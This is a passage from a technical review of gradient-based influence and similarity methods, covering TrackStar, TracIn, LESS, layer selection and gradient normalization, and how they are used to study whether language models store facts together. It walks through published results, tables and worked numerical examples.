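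A search of all 365 million passages in the model's training data showed the same pattern. BM25 had a higher mean reciprocal rank than TrackStar (0.687 versus 0.338), but TrackStar's passages raised the probability more (2.11 points versus 0.83).

This is strong evidence that TrackStar measures coupled change, but weaker evidence that it finds the text that taught the fact, because the test favours gradient scores. The test measures the effect of one small training step at the final weights, which is almost exactly what a gradient score estimates. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training may have little left to teach it by the end, and would then score badly on both measures. Chang and colleagues found fewer fact-stating passages among the top results for the most common facts, and suggest saturation as a possible reason.

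Some of the top passages seem relevant to the model's answers, and others don't. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was a biography of a different man named Alemayehu. The model may well have guessed the city from the name, so this could also be a correct result. For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and 1990s films, which seems to be noise. Overall, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. The model also got 1,592 of the questions wrong, and for many of those there may have been no learned fact to trace.

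The two measures came closer together as models grew and trained on more text. TrackStar's top results for larger models were more likely to state the fact, which suggests that better models depend more on text that states it. Results from small models, like those Sindlinger and colleagues used, may therefore understate how well gradient scores would work on current models.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) computed EK-FAC influence scores for five million training documents, using models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and asking each 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. A document containing the answer appeared in the top 500 for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. By design, each model got half of its factual questions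 wrong, which may have lowered both figures. For the mathematical questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 only 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

Some of the documents with factual answers were in Spanish or Portuguese. Shared wording alone can't easily explain this, although names and numbers often look the same in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

The study also compared pairs of questions by correlating their scores across all five million documents. Two questions that needed the same method, such as finding the slope of a line, often had similar scores. Most pairs of factual questions did not, as we would expect if each fact depended mainly on its own documents. To check whether the mathematical questions matched only because they looked alike, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. These mostly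 showed no correlation. In individual questions, though, the team found that the formatting of the worked steps accounted for some of the similarity.

The best way to test whether text that doesn't state a fact helped teach it is to delete that text and retrain the model. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dai and colleagues that did this for grammar. For 15 constructions, removing the most influential sentences that lacked the construction lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Ruis and colleagues ran a similar test on fine-tuning data for reasoning and reading comprehension. Removing the documents with the highest influence scores lowered accuracy more than removing documents chosen at random or by gradient similarity. The same experiment on facts would show whether sentences that name only one entity help teach facts.

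### The same problem when comparing two facts

Two facts can have more similar gradients if they share an answer, a template or an entity. A shared answer mainly affects the error-signal factor of the gradient cosine, while a shared template or entity mainly affects the input factor.

Two prompts can have similar gradients just because they have the same answer. "The capital of France is" and "The Louvre is in the city of" both end in "Paris", so their gradients might be similar because the model stores knowledge about Paris in one place, or because both raise the probability of the same word. To separate these explanations, we could add an unrelated prompt with the same answer, such as "The first name of the hotel heiress Ms Hilton is". If its gradient is as similar to the France prompt's as the Louvre prompt's is, the similarity has little to do with the city. Akyürek and colleagues used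 a cruder check, a baseline that gave every sentence with the right answer a score of 1 and every other sentence 0. Its mean reciprocal rank was only 0.15 on the real facts, so TracIn was doing more than matching answers. Shared answers probably also contribute to over-ripple errors.

"The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" share a template and differ by one word, so their gradients may be similar because of the wording. Rewording one of them, for example as "Japan's government sits in the city of", keeps the fact and removes most of the overlap. If the gradient similarity disappears, it came from the wording. Some of it may also reflect a real shared pathway for finding capitals, so a good test would use several rewordings and check how much similarity they have in common.

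The entity is the hardest of these to control for. DiCaprio's citizenship and his mother's name share a subject, and the word "DiCaprio" alone could make their gradients similar. But the model may also use the same early neurons to look up anything about him, as Yona and colleagues found for a number of well-known names. In that case, removing the effect of the shared name would also remove part of the shared pathway. It would be better to compare pairs of facts that all have the same subject and check whether pairs with more similar gradients change together more often.

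Sindlinger and colleagues used a subtraction that compares a right answer with a wrong one. This mostly cancels the effect of the prompt's wording, but a text that shares only the answer "France" still scores high.

### Testing wording as a rival explanation

In *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024) offer a good model for such controls, though they studied grammar rather than facts. They trained models with about 27 million, 70 million and 203 million parameters on Wikipedia. They then measured coupled change directly by fine-tuning a separate copy on each of 67 grammatical patterns and testing how its accuracy changed on the others.

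Their training examples were minimal pairs, such as "John did not see anything" and the ungrammatical "John did see anything". They subtracted the gradient for the bad sentence from the gradient for the good one, which cancelled most of what the sentences had in common. They kept only the weights where the two gradients clearly differed, on average about 5% of them. The cosine similarities between these differences correlated with the coupled changes at about 0.7 in all three models.

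The team also measured how much two patterns relied on the same weights, by dividing the number of weights selected for both by the number selected for either. In the largest model, this overlap had a correlation of 0.39 with the coupled changes, compared with 0.69 for the cosine and 0.46 for the product of the two measures. Knowing whether two patterns push the same weights in the same direction is therefore much more useful for predicting coupled change than knowing only that they are sensitive to those weights.

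Weber and colleagues then tested whether wording alone could explain the results. They measured how much vocabulary two patterns share and how much their word frequencies differ. They compared these measures with a grammatical explanation, which predicts that patterns from the same family, such as subject–verb agreement, will be similar. The table shows the strength of each correlation in the largest model.

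| Explanation | Coupled change | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same grammatical family | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Difference in word frequencies | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Grammar explained both gradient cosine and coupled change better than wording did. But the difference in word frequencies was about twice as strongly correlated with gradient cosine as with coupled change, so gradients seem to be more sensitive to word frequencies than coupled changes are. The separate correlations don't show how much the grammatical family adds once wording is taken into account, because patterns in the same family often share words. A regression that includes all the explanations at once would answer this. Weber and colleagues also acknowledge that they used sentences from the same templates for training and testing, so the models may have learned quirks of the templates.

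A similar study of facts could start with a few thousand pairs and record each pair's word overlap and whether the two facts share an answer, a subject, or a relation. It could then test whether gradient similarity predicts coupled changes better than these four simple features do. The correlations that Qin and colleagues reported for knowledge edits have not been tested this way.

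## Which layers should the gradients come from?

The gradients should come from the layers that will change if the goal is to predict how changing one fact will affect another. Nobody has shown which layers to use for finding out whether a model stores two facts together. Researchers have mostly compared layers by how well each layer's gradients pick out mislabeled, matching or useful training examples. The choice matters because a strong similarity in one layer can have almost no effect on the cosine similarity computed over the whole model.

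### How layers combine into one cosine

Let gₗ and g′ₗ be the parts of two facts' gradients that belong to layer l. The dot product for the whole model is the sum of the layers' dot products, so

whole-model cosine = Σₗ wₗ × cosineₗ, where wₗ = ‖gₗ‖‖g′ₗ‖ / (‖g‖‖g′‖)

Each layer's weight in the sum is the product of its two gradient lengths, divided by the product of the whole gradients' lengths.

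Suppose a model has two layers. Both gradients have length 1 in the first layer, where their cosine is 0.9, and length 3 in the second, where their cosine is 0. Each whole gradient has length √10, so the first layer gets a weight of 0.1 and the second 0.9. The whole-model cosine is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.09.

The weights add up to 1 only if the two facts' gradient lengths are in the same proportions across layers. Suppose one fact's gradient has length 1 in the first layer and 3 in the second, while the other's has length 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Each layer then gets a weight of 0.3, so the whole-model cosine is at most 0.6, even if the two gradients point in the same direction within each layer.

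The 0.09 in the first example is correct for training that changes both layers. A small gradient step of size η on the first fact raises its own log-probability by 10η and the second fact's by 0.9η, or 9% as much. If we train only the first layer, the increases are η and 0.9η, so the second fact gains 90% as much as the first. The right layers for measuring coupled change therefore depend on which weights someone plans to update. Shared storage has no such rule, and the whole-model cosine can be low even when the two facts overlap heavily in one layer.

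In large models, the layer most likely to dominate is the output matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, measured each layer's share of the squared gradient length on ordinary web text. In OLMo-32B, the output matrix had 27.8 times the share of an average layer. In a 64-layer model with that ratio, it would have about 30% of the total and an average layer about 1%, ignoring the word embeddings. Two facts with a cosine of 0.9 in one average layer and 0 everywhere else would have a whole-model cosine of about 0.01. (The shares could be different for the answers to facts that a model knows well.)

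Qin and colleagues computed GradSim over all the weights, so their scores may depend heavily on the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 XL also uses this matrix for its word embeddings, so the matrix's gradient mixes the effects of shared answers with those of shared words in the prompts. Chang and colleagues avoid some of this in TrackStar by leaving out the token embeddings and dividing each weight's gradient by its typical size.

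### What gradients reflect at different depths

At the output matrix, the error signal is the prediction error, which has one entry per token in the vocabulary. Comparing these errors entry by entry treats synonyms as unrelated. Ran and colleagues used the output matrix of a small model to rank seven texts by their similarity to "The cat is sleeping on the blanket." A text about cat food and blanket orders ranked above one about a feline dozing on a coverlet. When they converted the prediction errors into combinations of token vectors, so that related tokens counted as similar, the feline text ranked above the cat food text. Even the first ranking didn't depend only on shared words, since it put a text about a kitten napping on a throw in second place.

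Other late layers probably reflect the answer word too. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped individual layers and found that the first half of the layers mostly gathers information, while the second half mostly adjusts the next token's probabilities.

At the input end of the model, a word's embedding gets a gradient only if the word is in the prompt. The dot product for this layer therefore includes only words that both prompts contain. "The capital of France is" and "The Louvre is in the city of" share "The", "of" and "is", so any similarity between their embedding gradients comes from those three words, unless the model also adds a special token to every prompt.

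Many studies, including some that use causal tracing, locate facts in the middle layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* gives some support for using gradients from those layers. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the team took the 10,000 most influential texts for a query and ranked them again using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the query "Inflation is often measured using", with the answer "the Consumer Price Index", the top texts for the lower and upper thirds contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index", while the top text for the middle third discussed the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence without using that phrase.

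So the middle layers seem better at matching subject matter. But the same study found that for simple factual completions like this one, influence was concentrated in the upper layers. The layers with the most influence on a factual answer may therefore be the ones whose gradients mostly match its words.

Even without the embeddings and the output matrix, gradient similarity can depend more on the format of the answer than on the content of the question. Kim and colleagues left out these layers so that shared answer words couldn't directly raise the similarity. They then rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true-or-false, multiple choice and JSON, and tested eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. After a correction for noise in the individual gradients, the cosine similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same type of format,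 and about 0 between versions of the same benchmark in different types of format.

Some of that difference may be real. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can use separate components to recall the same fact in different formats. When it does, the gradients should differ too. But a high cosine between two multiple-choice questions could come entirely from their shared format.

### The case for word embeddings

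For a long time, influence studies used only the last layer because this took less compute. Yeh and colleagues argued in 2022 that the first layer was better, because of what they called the cancellation effect. A weight's gradients can be large but push it in conflicting directions, leaving it almost unchanged, as happened with the biases in their news classifier. Those gradients add a lot to the influence scores but reveal little about what the model learned.

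They measured the effect with a ratio:

C(W) = Σ_c Σ_x η_c ‖∇_W loss(x)‖ / Σ_c ‖W_{c+1} − W_c‖

where W is a group of weights, c runs over the checkpoints saved during training, x runs over the training examples, and η_c is the learning rate. The top adds up the sizes of all the pushes, and the bottom adds up how far the weights moved. If two examples push a single weight by +3 and −2, the ratio is 5/1 = 5. If they push it by +3 and −3, the ratio is infinite.

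The table gives their results for the four layers of the news classifier. The average cosine is for pairs of gradients from different test articles. For the last column, they deleted the training examples that seemed to support a prediction most, retrained the model, and measured the change in its prediction for the right topic. A larger fall means the examples picked using that layer's gradients mattered more.

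| Layer | Average cosine | Cancellation ratio | Change after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | +0.012 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 |

Layers with less cancellation did better, but with only four layers, many other properties that change with depth would also fit the results. The gap between layers was larger in BERT models, which are small transformers. On a test of toxic comments, deleting the examples chosen by embedding gradients changed the prediction by −0.100 on average, compared with −0.013 for those chosen by last-layer gradients.

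Embedding gradients also capture more than word overlap, because backpropagation carries information from the later layers down to the embeddings. Yeh and colleagues compared the gradients for the word "not" in several sentence pairs. The dot product was 0.34 between the gradients for two pairs that used "not" in a similar way ("I do not like him" and "I do not like to read"). It was −0.05 when one of the pairs used "not" in the phrase "not only".

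Yeh and colleagues limit their claim about the last layer to models that produce a single classification score, and note that it may not hold for models that generate text. The reasoning behind the cancellation ratio is also a poor fit for comparing facts. They avoid later layers because many examples share the same "logic" there, which makes it hard to tell which examples mattered. But someone studying shared storage is looking for weights that several facts share, and avoiding those layers could exclude them.

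The average cosines are useful in either case. In this classifier, a cosine of 0.2 would be unusually high for the first layer but slightly below average for the last. A study of facts should likewise compare each pair's cosine with the average for unrelated facts in the same layer.

### A larger comparison of layers

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the cancellation ratio on four larger models: RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They used eight tasks from the GLUE language benchmark, with up to 4,500 training examples each, and flipped 20% of the training labels. After fine-tuning on this noisy data, they used gradients from one part of the model at a time to score each training example by how much it seemed to help on a validation set. They then removed the lowest-scoring 30%, trained again and measured accuracy. They repeated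 this with ten random seeds for each setting.

Word embeddings did have the lowest cancellation ratio in the three models for which Vitel and Chhabra report it. But the ratio hardly predicted accuracy after filtering, with rank correlations between −0.3 and 0.3. Their test differed somewhat from the original one by Yeh and colleagues. They computed the ratio at a single checkpoint, and they removed many examples to improve overall accuracy rather than a few to change one prediction. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against using the ratio to clean data than against the original experiments.

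They also prove that weights with high cancellation can improve the scores. For example, suppose a mislabeled example has the gradient (1, 1) and a correct one has (1, −1). Their gradients for the second weight cancel completely, so its ratio is infinite. If a validation example has the gradient (1, −1), the first weight alone gives both training examples a score of 1. With both weights, the mislabeled example scores 0 and the correct one scores 2, because their gradients for the second weight have opposite signs.

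Vitel and Chhabra divided each model's attention layers into four equal groups. The next table shows how often each part of the model beat the others when they scored examples by gradient cosine.

| Source of gradients | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| First quarter | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
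| Third quarter | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Last quarter | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Classification head | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Early and middle layers generally did best, but RoBERTa-Large did best with later layers when the scores used the cosine or a curvature correction, and with word embeddings when they used the plain dot product. In Llama, gradients from no part of the model did better than removing examples at random, so the ranking of its layers is weak evidence of which ones are useful.

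We can learn even less from these results about the weights that store facts. Vitel and Chhabra fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added alongside them. They added these only to the query and value matrices in the attention layers. The comparison therefore leaves out the MLPs, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits.

### Ranks and votes instead of averages

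Influence methods usually add or average the scores from different layers, so one layer with very large scores can outweigh the others. Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives. The rank method ranks the training examples within each layer, separately for each validation example, and adds up the ranks. The vote method gives k votes to the lowest-scoring example in each layer, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. Examples with the most votes are removed first. Both methods ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong.

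Suppose examples A, B and C score −1, 1 and 2 in each of three layers, and 10, 1 and 2 in a fourth. Their average scores are 1.75, 1 and 2, so averaging would remove B, although A scores lowest in three of the four layers. If we instead count how many examples score lower than each one in every layer and add up the counts, the totals are 2, 3 and 7, so A is removed first. Voting with k = 2 also removes A. The lowest-scoring example in each layer gets two votes and the next lowest gets one, so A gets six votes, B five and C one.

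Voting improved the results for the dot product and the curvature-corrected score on Mistral, but worsened them for the cosine. It also changed which layers looked best. With dot products, Mistral's classification head rose from 12th place to joint first when voting replaced averaging. Its poor result under averaging was therefore partly due to how the scores were combined, and other comparisons of layers could have the same problem.

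The rank method would be easy to adapt to facts. A researcher could rank all the pairs of facts by gradient cosine within each layer, then average each pair's ranks across layers so that every layer counts equally. But if two facts overlap in only one layer, the average would hide the overlap just as the whole-model cosine does, so it would be better to report each layer's cosines as well.

### Can a few matrices replace the full gradient?

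Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, compared individual weight matrices instead of whole layers. They used a 1.2-billion-parameter version of OLMo, which has 113 matrices including the word embeddings, and 988 prompts with their answers from its fine-tuning data. Another model paraphrased each prompt and its answer. They tested whether the paraphrase's gradient had a higher cosine with the original's gradient than with the gradients of four similarly worded examples. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

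The full gradient identified the original 99.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 21.8% in a harder version that kept the paraphrased prompt but used a new answer written by OLMo. With 988 examples, 21.8% is not clearly better than guessing.

They then built a smaller set of matrices by repeatedly adding the one that improved accuracy most. This set reached 99.8% accuracy on the paraphrases with less than 5% of the parameters, and about 36% on the new answers. Because they chose the matrices by accuracy on this task, some of the improvement could be overfitting, and a fresh set of examples would be a fairer test. Still, the result suggests that the full gradient can obscure a useful signal from a few matrices. They also tried random projection, which compresses the full gradient while roughly preserving its cosines. It reproduced those cosines almost perfectly but didn't find the originals as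 often as the selected matrices did.

The drop from 99.3% to 21.8% probably has a lot to do with using answers sampled from the model. When a model samples an answer from its own probabilities, the gradient of the log-probability averages exactly zero over all the answers it could give, so the gradient for any one answer depends heavily on which words happened to come up. Middle layers did worse than early and late ones in this version of the test, the opposite of what Vitel and Chhabra generally found. The best layers seem to depend on the task as well as the model.

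### Choosing layers for pairs of facts

*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, 2026) uses a criterion that would be easier to apply to facts, because it doesn't need a list of right answers. The method is to reword each example several times and look for a layer where gradients are large but change little with the wording. This always selected layers near the middle, which were layers 12 to 16 of the 32 in LLaMA-2 7B and layers 18 to 23 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B.

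They used gradients from the selected layer to choose fine-tuning data for five benchmarks. When they reworded the benchmark questions, the chosen sets overlapped by 56% on average in LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 48% to 49% for two methods that use all layers. Averaging the similarity scores from three or five layers, instead of using one, improved the fine-tuned models' results by at most 0.22 percentage points.

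A layer whose gradients change little when a prompt is reworded would help with facts that share a template. But stable gradients don't show that the layer stores the facts, since they could reflect the answer word, which stays the same when the prompt is reworded. Requiring stability could also rule out a layer that stores a fact but that the model uses only for some wordings.

Akyürek and colleagues chose layers by how well their gradients traced facts to the training text that states them, which is a different task from comparing two facts. Huang and colleagues did compare facts with each other, but only in the edited layer, so they didn't test whether other layers would have predicted the updates better. Baser and colleagues compared several layers, but they used hidden states rather than gradients.

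A direct test could start with a few hundred pairs of facts and record the gradient cosine for each pair in every layer. Researchers would then edit one fact in each pair, measure the change in the other, and choose the layer whose cosines best predict those changes. They would need to check that layer on new pairs and with an editing method that changes different weights, since a layer might do well only because the first method edits it. To test whether the layer's cosines also indicate shared weights, they would have to remove the components that produce one answer and see whether the cosines predict which other answers fail.

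## What does normalizing gradients fix, and what does it hide?

Normalizing a gradient means dividing it by its length, which turns the dot product of two gradients into their cosine similarity. This stops a few examples with very large gradients from dominating a ranking, and it removes much of the effect of text length. But cosine similarity doesn't show how large an effect will be, and it gives a near-zero gradient as much weight as any other. The second problem matters most for facts that a model knows well, which are usually the ones researchers want to compare.

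### When the two measures disagree

Suppose we want to know which of two neighbors is closer to a fact with the gradient (3, 4). Neighbor A has the gradient (6, 0) and neighbor B has (0.6, 0.8). A is closer by dot product (18 versus 5), but B is closer by cosine (1 versus 0.6).

Both rankings are correct. A gradient step of size 0.001 on the fact raises A's log-probability by about 0.018 and B's by about 0.005, as the dot products predict. The cosine divides each rise by the largest rise that a step of the same size could produce, which comes from stepping along A's or B's own gradient. The step on our fact points along B's gradient, so B's rise is 100% of its maximum, while A's is 60%. A's rise is still larger because A's log-probability is more sensitive to the weights.

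The dot product is therefore better for predicting which answer will change most after a small gradient step, while the cosine is better for checking whether the gradients of two facts point in the same direction.

### Large gradients and text length

Dot products work badly when gradient lengths vary a lot. When Chang and colleagues searched 365 million web passages for text that states a fact, the dot product had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.003, compared with 0.252 for cosine similarity. The dot product often returned long, irrelevant passages.

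Training for one step on the passages ranked highest by cosine also raised the probability of the right answer much more than training on those ranked highest by dot product, by 1.95 percentage points compared with 0.04. This is odd, because the dot product should predict the size of the change. Chang and colleagues call a similar result somewhat surprising and conclude that normalizing removes noise. The optimizer may also have contributed. The dot product assumes that a gradient twice as long moves the weights twice as far, but optimizers such as Adafactor, which they used, usually limit the size of a single step.

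The benefit isn't always this large. When Akyürek and colleagues removed normalization from TracIn, its mean reciprocal rank fell by 0.33 with gradients from pretraining but by only 0.03 with gradients from fine-tuning, a drop within the margin of error. Liu and Yang (2024) found the same problem with individual tokens when they traced leaked private information back to training text. Samples containing a few tokens with very large gradients often ranked above the samples that mattered most.

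Work on images also gives the cosine some support. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) cites a 2021 comparison in which the gradient cosine did best on three basic tests. One checked whether the scores change when the model's weights are randomized, and the other two checked whether the top matches belong to the same class or subclass as the test image. None of these tests measures how well a score predicts the size of a change.

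Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) described the length problem early, in *LESS*. When they averaged the loss over the tokens of each answer, as most fine-tuning does, longer answers had smaller gradients. They then used LLaMA-2 7B to choose 5% of a pool of 270,000 training examples for each of three benchmarks, once by dot product and once by cosine similarity. The table shows the accuracy after fine-tuning on the chosen examples, with their average length in brackets.

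| Benchmark | Random choice | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA (short answers) | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH (worked reasoning) | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Selecting by dot product yielded very short examples for all three benchmarks and did worse than random selection on two of them. Selecting by cosine yielded longer examples for benchmarks that required longer answers. It still yielded short ones for MMLU, probably because MMLU's answers are single letters. Kim and colleagues found that letter answers were 3.7 times as common among the examples LESS selected for MMLU as in the whole pool.

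Xia and colleagues suggest a simple model of why longer answers have smaller gradients. Suppose each token's gradient is a signal common to the whole answer, with length 1, plus independent random noise of length 3. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the noise. The gradient of a one-token answer then has a typical length of √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, and that of a 100-token answer √(1 + 9/100), or about 1.04. In this model, short answers fill the top 5% because their dot products vary more, not because they are higher on average. Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise is independent, since the tokens in a text are related.

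The bias reverses if we sum the token gradients instead of averaging them. In the same model, the 100-token answer's gradient then has a length of about 104. Chang and colleagues summed over tokens, which is why their dot product favored long passages. Kim and colleagues describe LESS as using the cosine to stop long answers from dominating, but Xia and colleagues reported a bias towards short ones. The cosine is the same either way, because the summed and averaged gradients differ only in length.

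Later work on choosing training data mostly follows LESS in normalizing gradients. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) found that examples with more answer tokens tended to have shorter gradients throughout a fine-tuning run, and normalizes for that reason. *ClusterUCB* (2025) does the same. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that gradient length falls roughly as 1/log T for a text of T tokens, and multiplies gradients by log T instead of normalizing them. This corrects for the typical effect of text length but keeps other differences in gradient size.

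Normalizing may not remove the whole bias. In *TRIM* (2025), the examples that LESS chose for a set of math problems averaged 323 tokens, compared with 446 for *TRIM*'s own method. That comparison doesn't show which average is closer to ideal.

### Short fragments

The cosine can also favor very short texts because a single mention of an entity gets more weight in them. Verbless fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of K-FAC's top results on Wikipedia, and most of them named one of the fact's entities. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these results to normalization.

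For example, suppose every token adds a gradient of the same length, at right angles to all the others, and only the token for "Aires" matches the fact. In a six-token fragment, that token's gradient has a cosine of 1/√6, or 0.41, with the total. In a 40-token sentence, the cosine is 1/√40, or 0.16. The same mention scores about 2.6 times as high in the fragment.

The explanation is plausible, but ranking the same sentences without normalization would test it better. We would also need to know how common such fragments are in Wikipedia overall.

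This problem is smaller for pairs of facts because their answers are usually only a few tokens long, but length can still affect the dot product. If "Addis Ababa" is two tokens, the model will assign the second a probability close to 1 after seeing the first, so averaging over both tokens roughly halves the gradient but hardly changes the cosine.

### When the model is almost certain

A well-known fact has a gradient close to zero, and normalizing scales it up to full length. To see what this magnifies, recall the error signal at the softmax, the function that turns the model's output scores into probabilities. It is p − 1 for the right word, where p is that word's probability, and the predicted probability for every other word. We can write the whole signal as

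error signal = (1 − p) × (−1 for the right word, rⱼ for each wrong word j)

where rⱼ is word j's share of the probability left over for wrong answers. The cosine cancels the first factor and keeps the second one, which depends on the leftover shares however small 1 − p is.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.999 to "Paris" after "The capital of France is" and to "Rome" after "The capital of Italy is". If the remaining 0.001 goes to "Lyon" for France and "Milan" for Italy, the two error signals have no words in common and their cosine is 0. If it goes to "Rome" for France and "Paris" for Italy, each signal raises the word that the other lowers, and their cosine is −1. The model gives the same answers with the same confidence in both cases.

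The dot product of the error signals is 0 in the first case and −0.000002 in the second, so it correctly predicts that in both cases a small step on one fact will hardly affect the other. The cosine, however, makes the two cases look completely different.

The same thing happens when two facts share an answer, as the France and Louvre prompts do. The cosine of their error signals is 1 if the model gives all the leftover probability to the same wrong word for both prompts, and 0.5 if it gives it to a different wrong word for each.

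These leftover probabilities show which answers the model might confuse, but they are little evidence of where it stores the right answer. Qin and colleagues used cosine similarity for GradSim, so for facts the models knew very well, part of the score may reflect unlikely wrong answers.

Taking the gradient of a different quantity may not help. TRAK uses the margin, log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient for a one-token answer is the gradient of log p divided by 1 − p. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the gradient from shrinking to zero but doesn't change its direction, so every cosine stays the same. Using the gradient of the right word's raw output score would avoid the problem, but it would leave out competition from other words. Chang and colleagues tried several output functions and found that ordinary loss gradients worked best for tracing facts.

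Akyürek and colleagues limited themselves to newly learned facts. Researchers studying stored facts can't do that, but they could check whether their results hold without the facts whose answers have a probability above, say, 0.99.

### Other adjustments that change the score

Researchers often adjust gradients in other ways before comparing them. Suppose two facts have the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the first weight has a large gradient for almost every fact. The table shows how each adjustment changes their cosine if we treat each weight as a separate layer. In the table, ḡ = (10, 0) is the average gradient over many facts, and √V = (10, 1) is the typical size of each entry.

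| Adjustment | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | g·g′ / (‖g‖‖g′‖) | 0.98 |
| Normalize each layer | average over layers of gₗ·g′ₗ / (‖gₗ‖‖g′ₗ‖) | 0 |
| Subtract the average gradient | cosine of g − ḡ and g′ − ḡ | −1 |
| Rescale each weight | cosine of g/√V and g′/√V | 0 |
| Random projection | cosine of Rg and Rg′ | about 0.98 |

Normalizing each layer stops layers with large gradients from dominating the score. *Grad Detect* (2026), a method for detecting language models' false statements, computes a separate cosine similarity for each layer because gradient size varies with text length and vocabulary. Averaging these cosines gives every layer equal weight, including layers where both gradients are close to zero.

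Subtracting the average gradient removes a direction that nearly all the facts share, perhaps because their prompts have the same form. TrackStar only shrinks the common directions. When Chang and colleagues also included the questions' gradients in estimating these directions, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.295 to 0.365.

Common directions can also be useful, though. *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left* illustrates this with a small classifier of handwritten digits. An image of the same digit outscored one of a different digit 71.9% of the time, but only 64.1% of the time after the directions common to the training images were shrunk. Removing a common direction can also be a mistake when predicting coupled change, because a gradient step on one fact moves the weights along that direction.

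**Rescaling as the Adam optimizer does** is meant to match the steps that training actually takes. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

Apart from some small corrections, Adam's step is proportional to m/√v. LESS takes the cosine between this step for a training example and the ordinary gradient for a target example. In a test on the three benchmarks, average accuracy was 50.5 with Adam's step, slightly higher than the 49.7 with the plain gradient. It was 47.8 with only the signs of the gradient's entries and 46.0 with random examples.

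TrackStar instead divides both gradients by √V, where V is the optimizer's record of squared gradients. Adding this step to plain cosine similarity raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.266 to 0.300 when Chang and colleagues searched Wikipedia sentences. When Akyürek and colleagues removed a similar adjustment from TracIn, the score fell by 0.07 with pretraining gradients.

**Random projection** makes gradients small enough to store. It multiplies each gradient by a matrix R with d rows of random numbers, often just +1 and −1, and divides by √d:

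projected gradient = Rg/√d

Projection preserves dot products on average but adds random error to each one. For two unrelated gradients, the error in the cosine is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.01 for 8,192, so a cosine of 0.01 between two facts would be meaningless in either case. In LESS, average accuracy rose from 48.4 with 1,024 dimensions to 49.7 with 8,192, though Xia and colleagues ran this test only once. Hinterleitner and colleagues got a near-perfect match on paraphrases with only 1% of the original size. Projection therefore adds little error if d is large enough, but it keeps any problems that the original cosine had.

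### What a study should report

A cosine of 0.1 could be high or low, depending on how similar the gradients of unrelated facts are. Kim and colleagues give a good example of how to measure such a baseline. They compared 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither questions nor answer format. The average similarity was −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.008, so they treated anything within 0.02 of zero as no similarity.

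That range doesn't transfer directly to other studies, because each value averages thousands of pairs of examples, and similarities for single pairs of facts would vary much more. The average for unrelated pairs may not be zero either. In LESS, none of the training examples had a negative similarity to the MMLU examples, possibly because the Adam step for every training example includes the same earlier value of m.

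A study of facts should therefore compute its own baseline from several hundred unrelated pairs, using the same model, layers and adjustments. The unrelated pairs should match the related ones in prompt format, answer length and answer probability. If the unrelated pairs have an average cosine of 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.04, a cosine of 0.1 is only half a standard deviation above the baseline.

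Wording adds noise too, which pulls cosines towards zero. Kim and colleagues correct for noise between examples, and we can adapt their formula to facts by writing each fact in several ways:

corrected cosine = average cosine between A and B / √(c_A × c_B)

Here c_A is the average cosine between different wordings of fact A, and c_B is the same average for fact B. If c_A is 0.5, c_B is 0.2, and the average cosine between the two facts is 0.1, the corrected value is about 0.32. The correction is unreliable when c_A or c_B is close to zero, so a study should report the uncorrected values as well.

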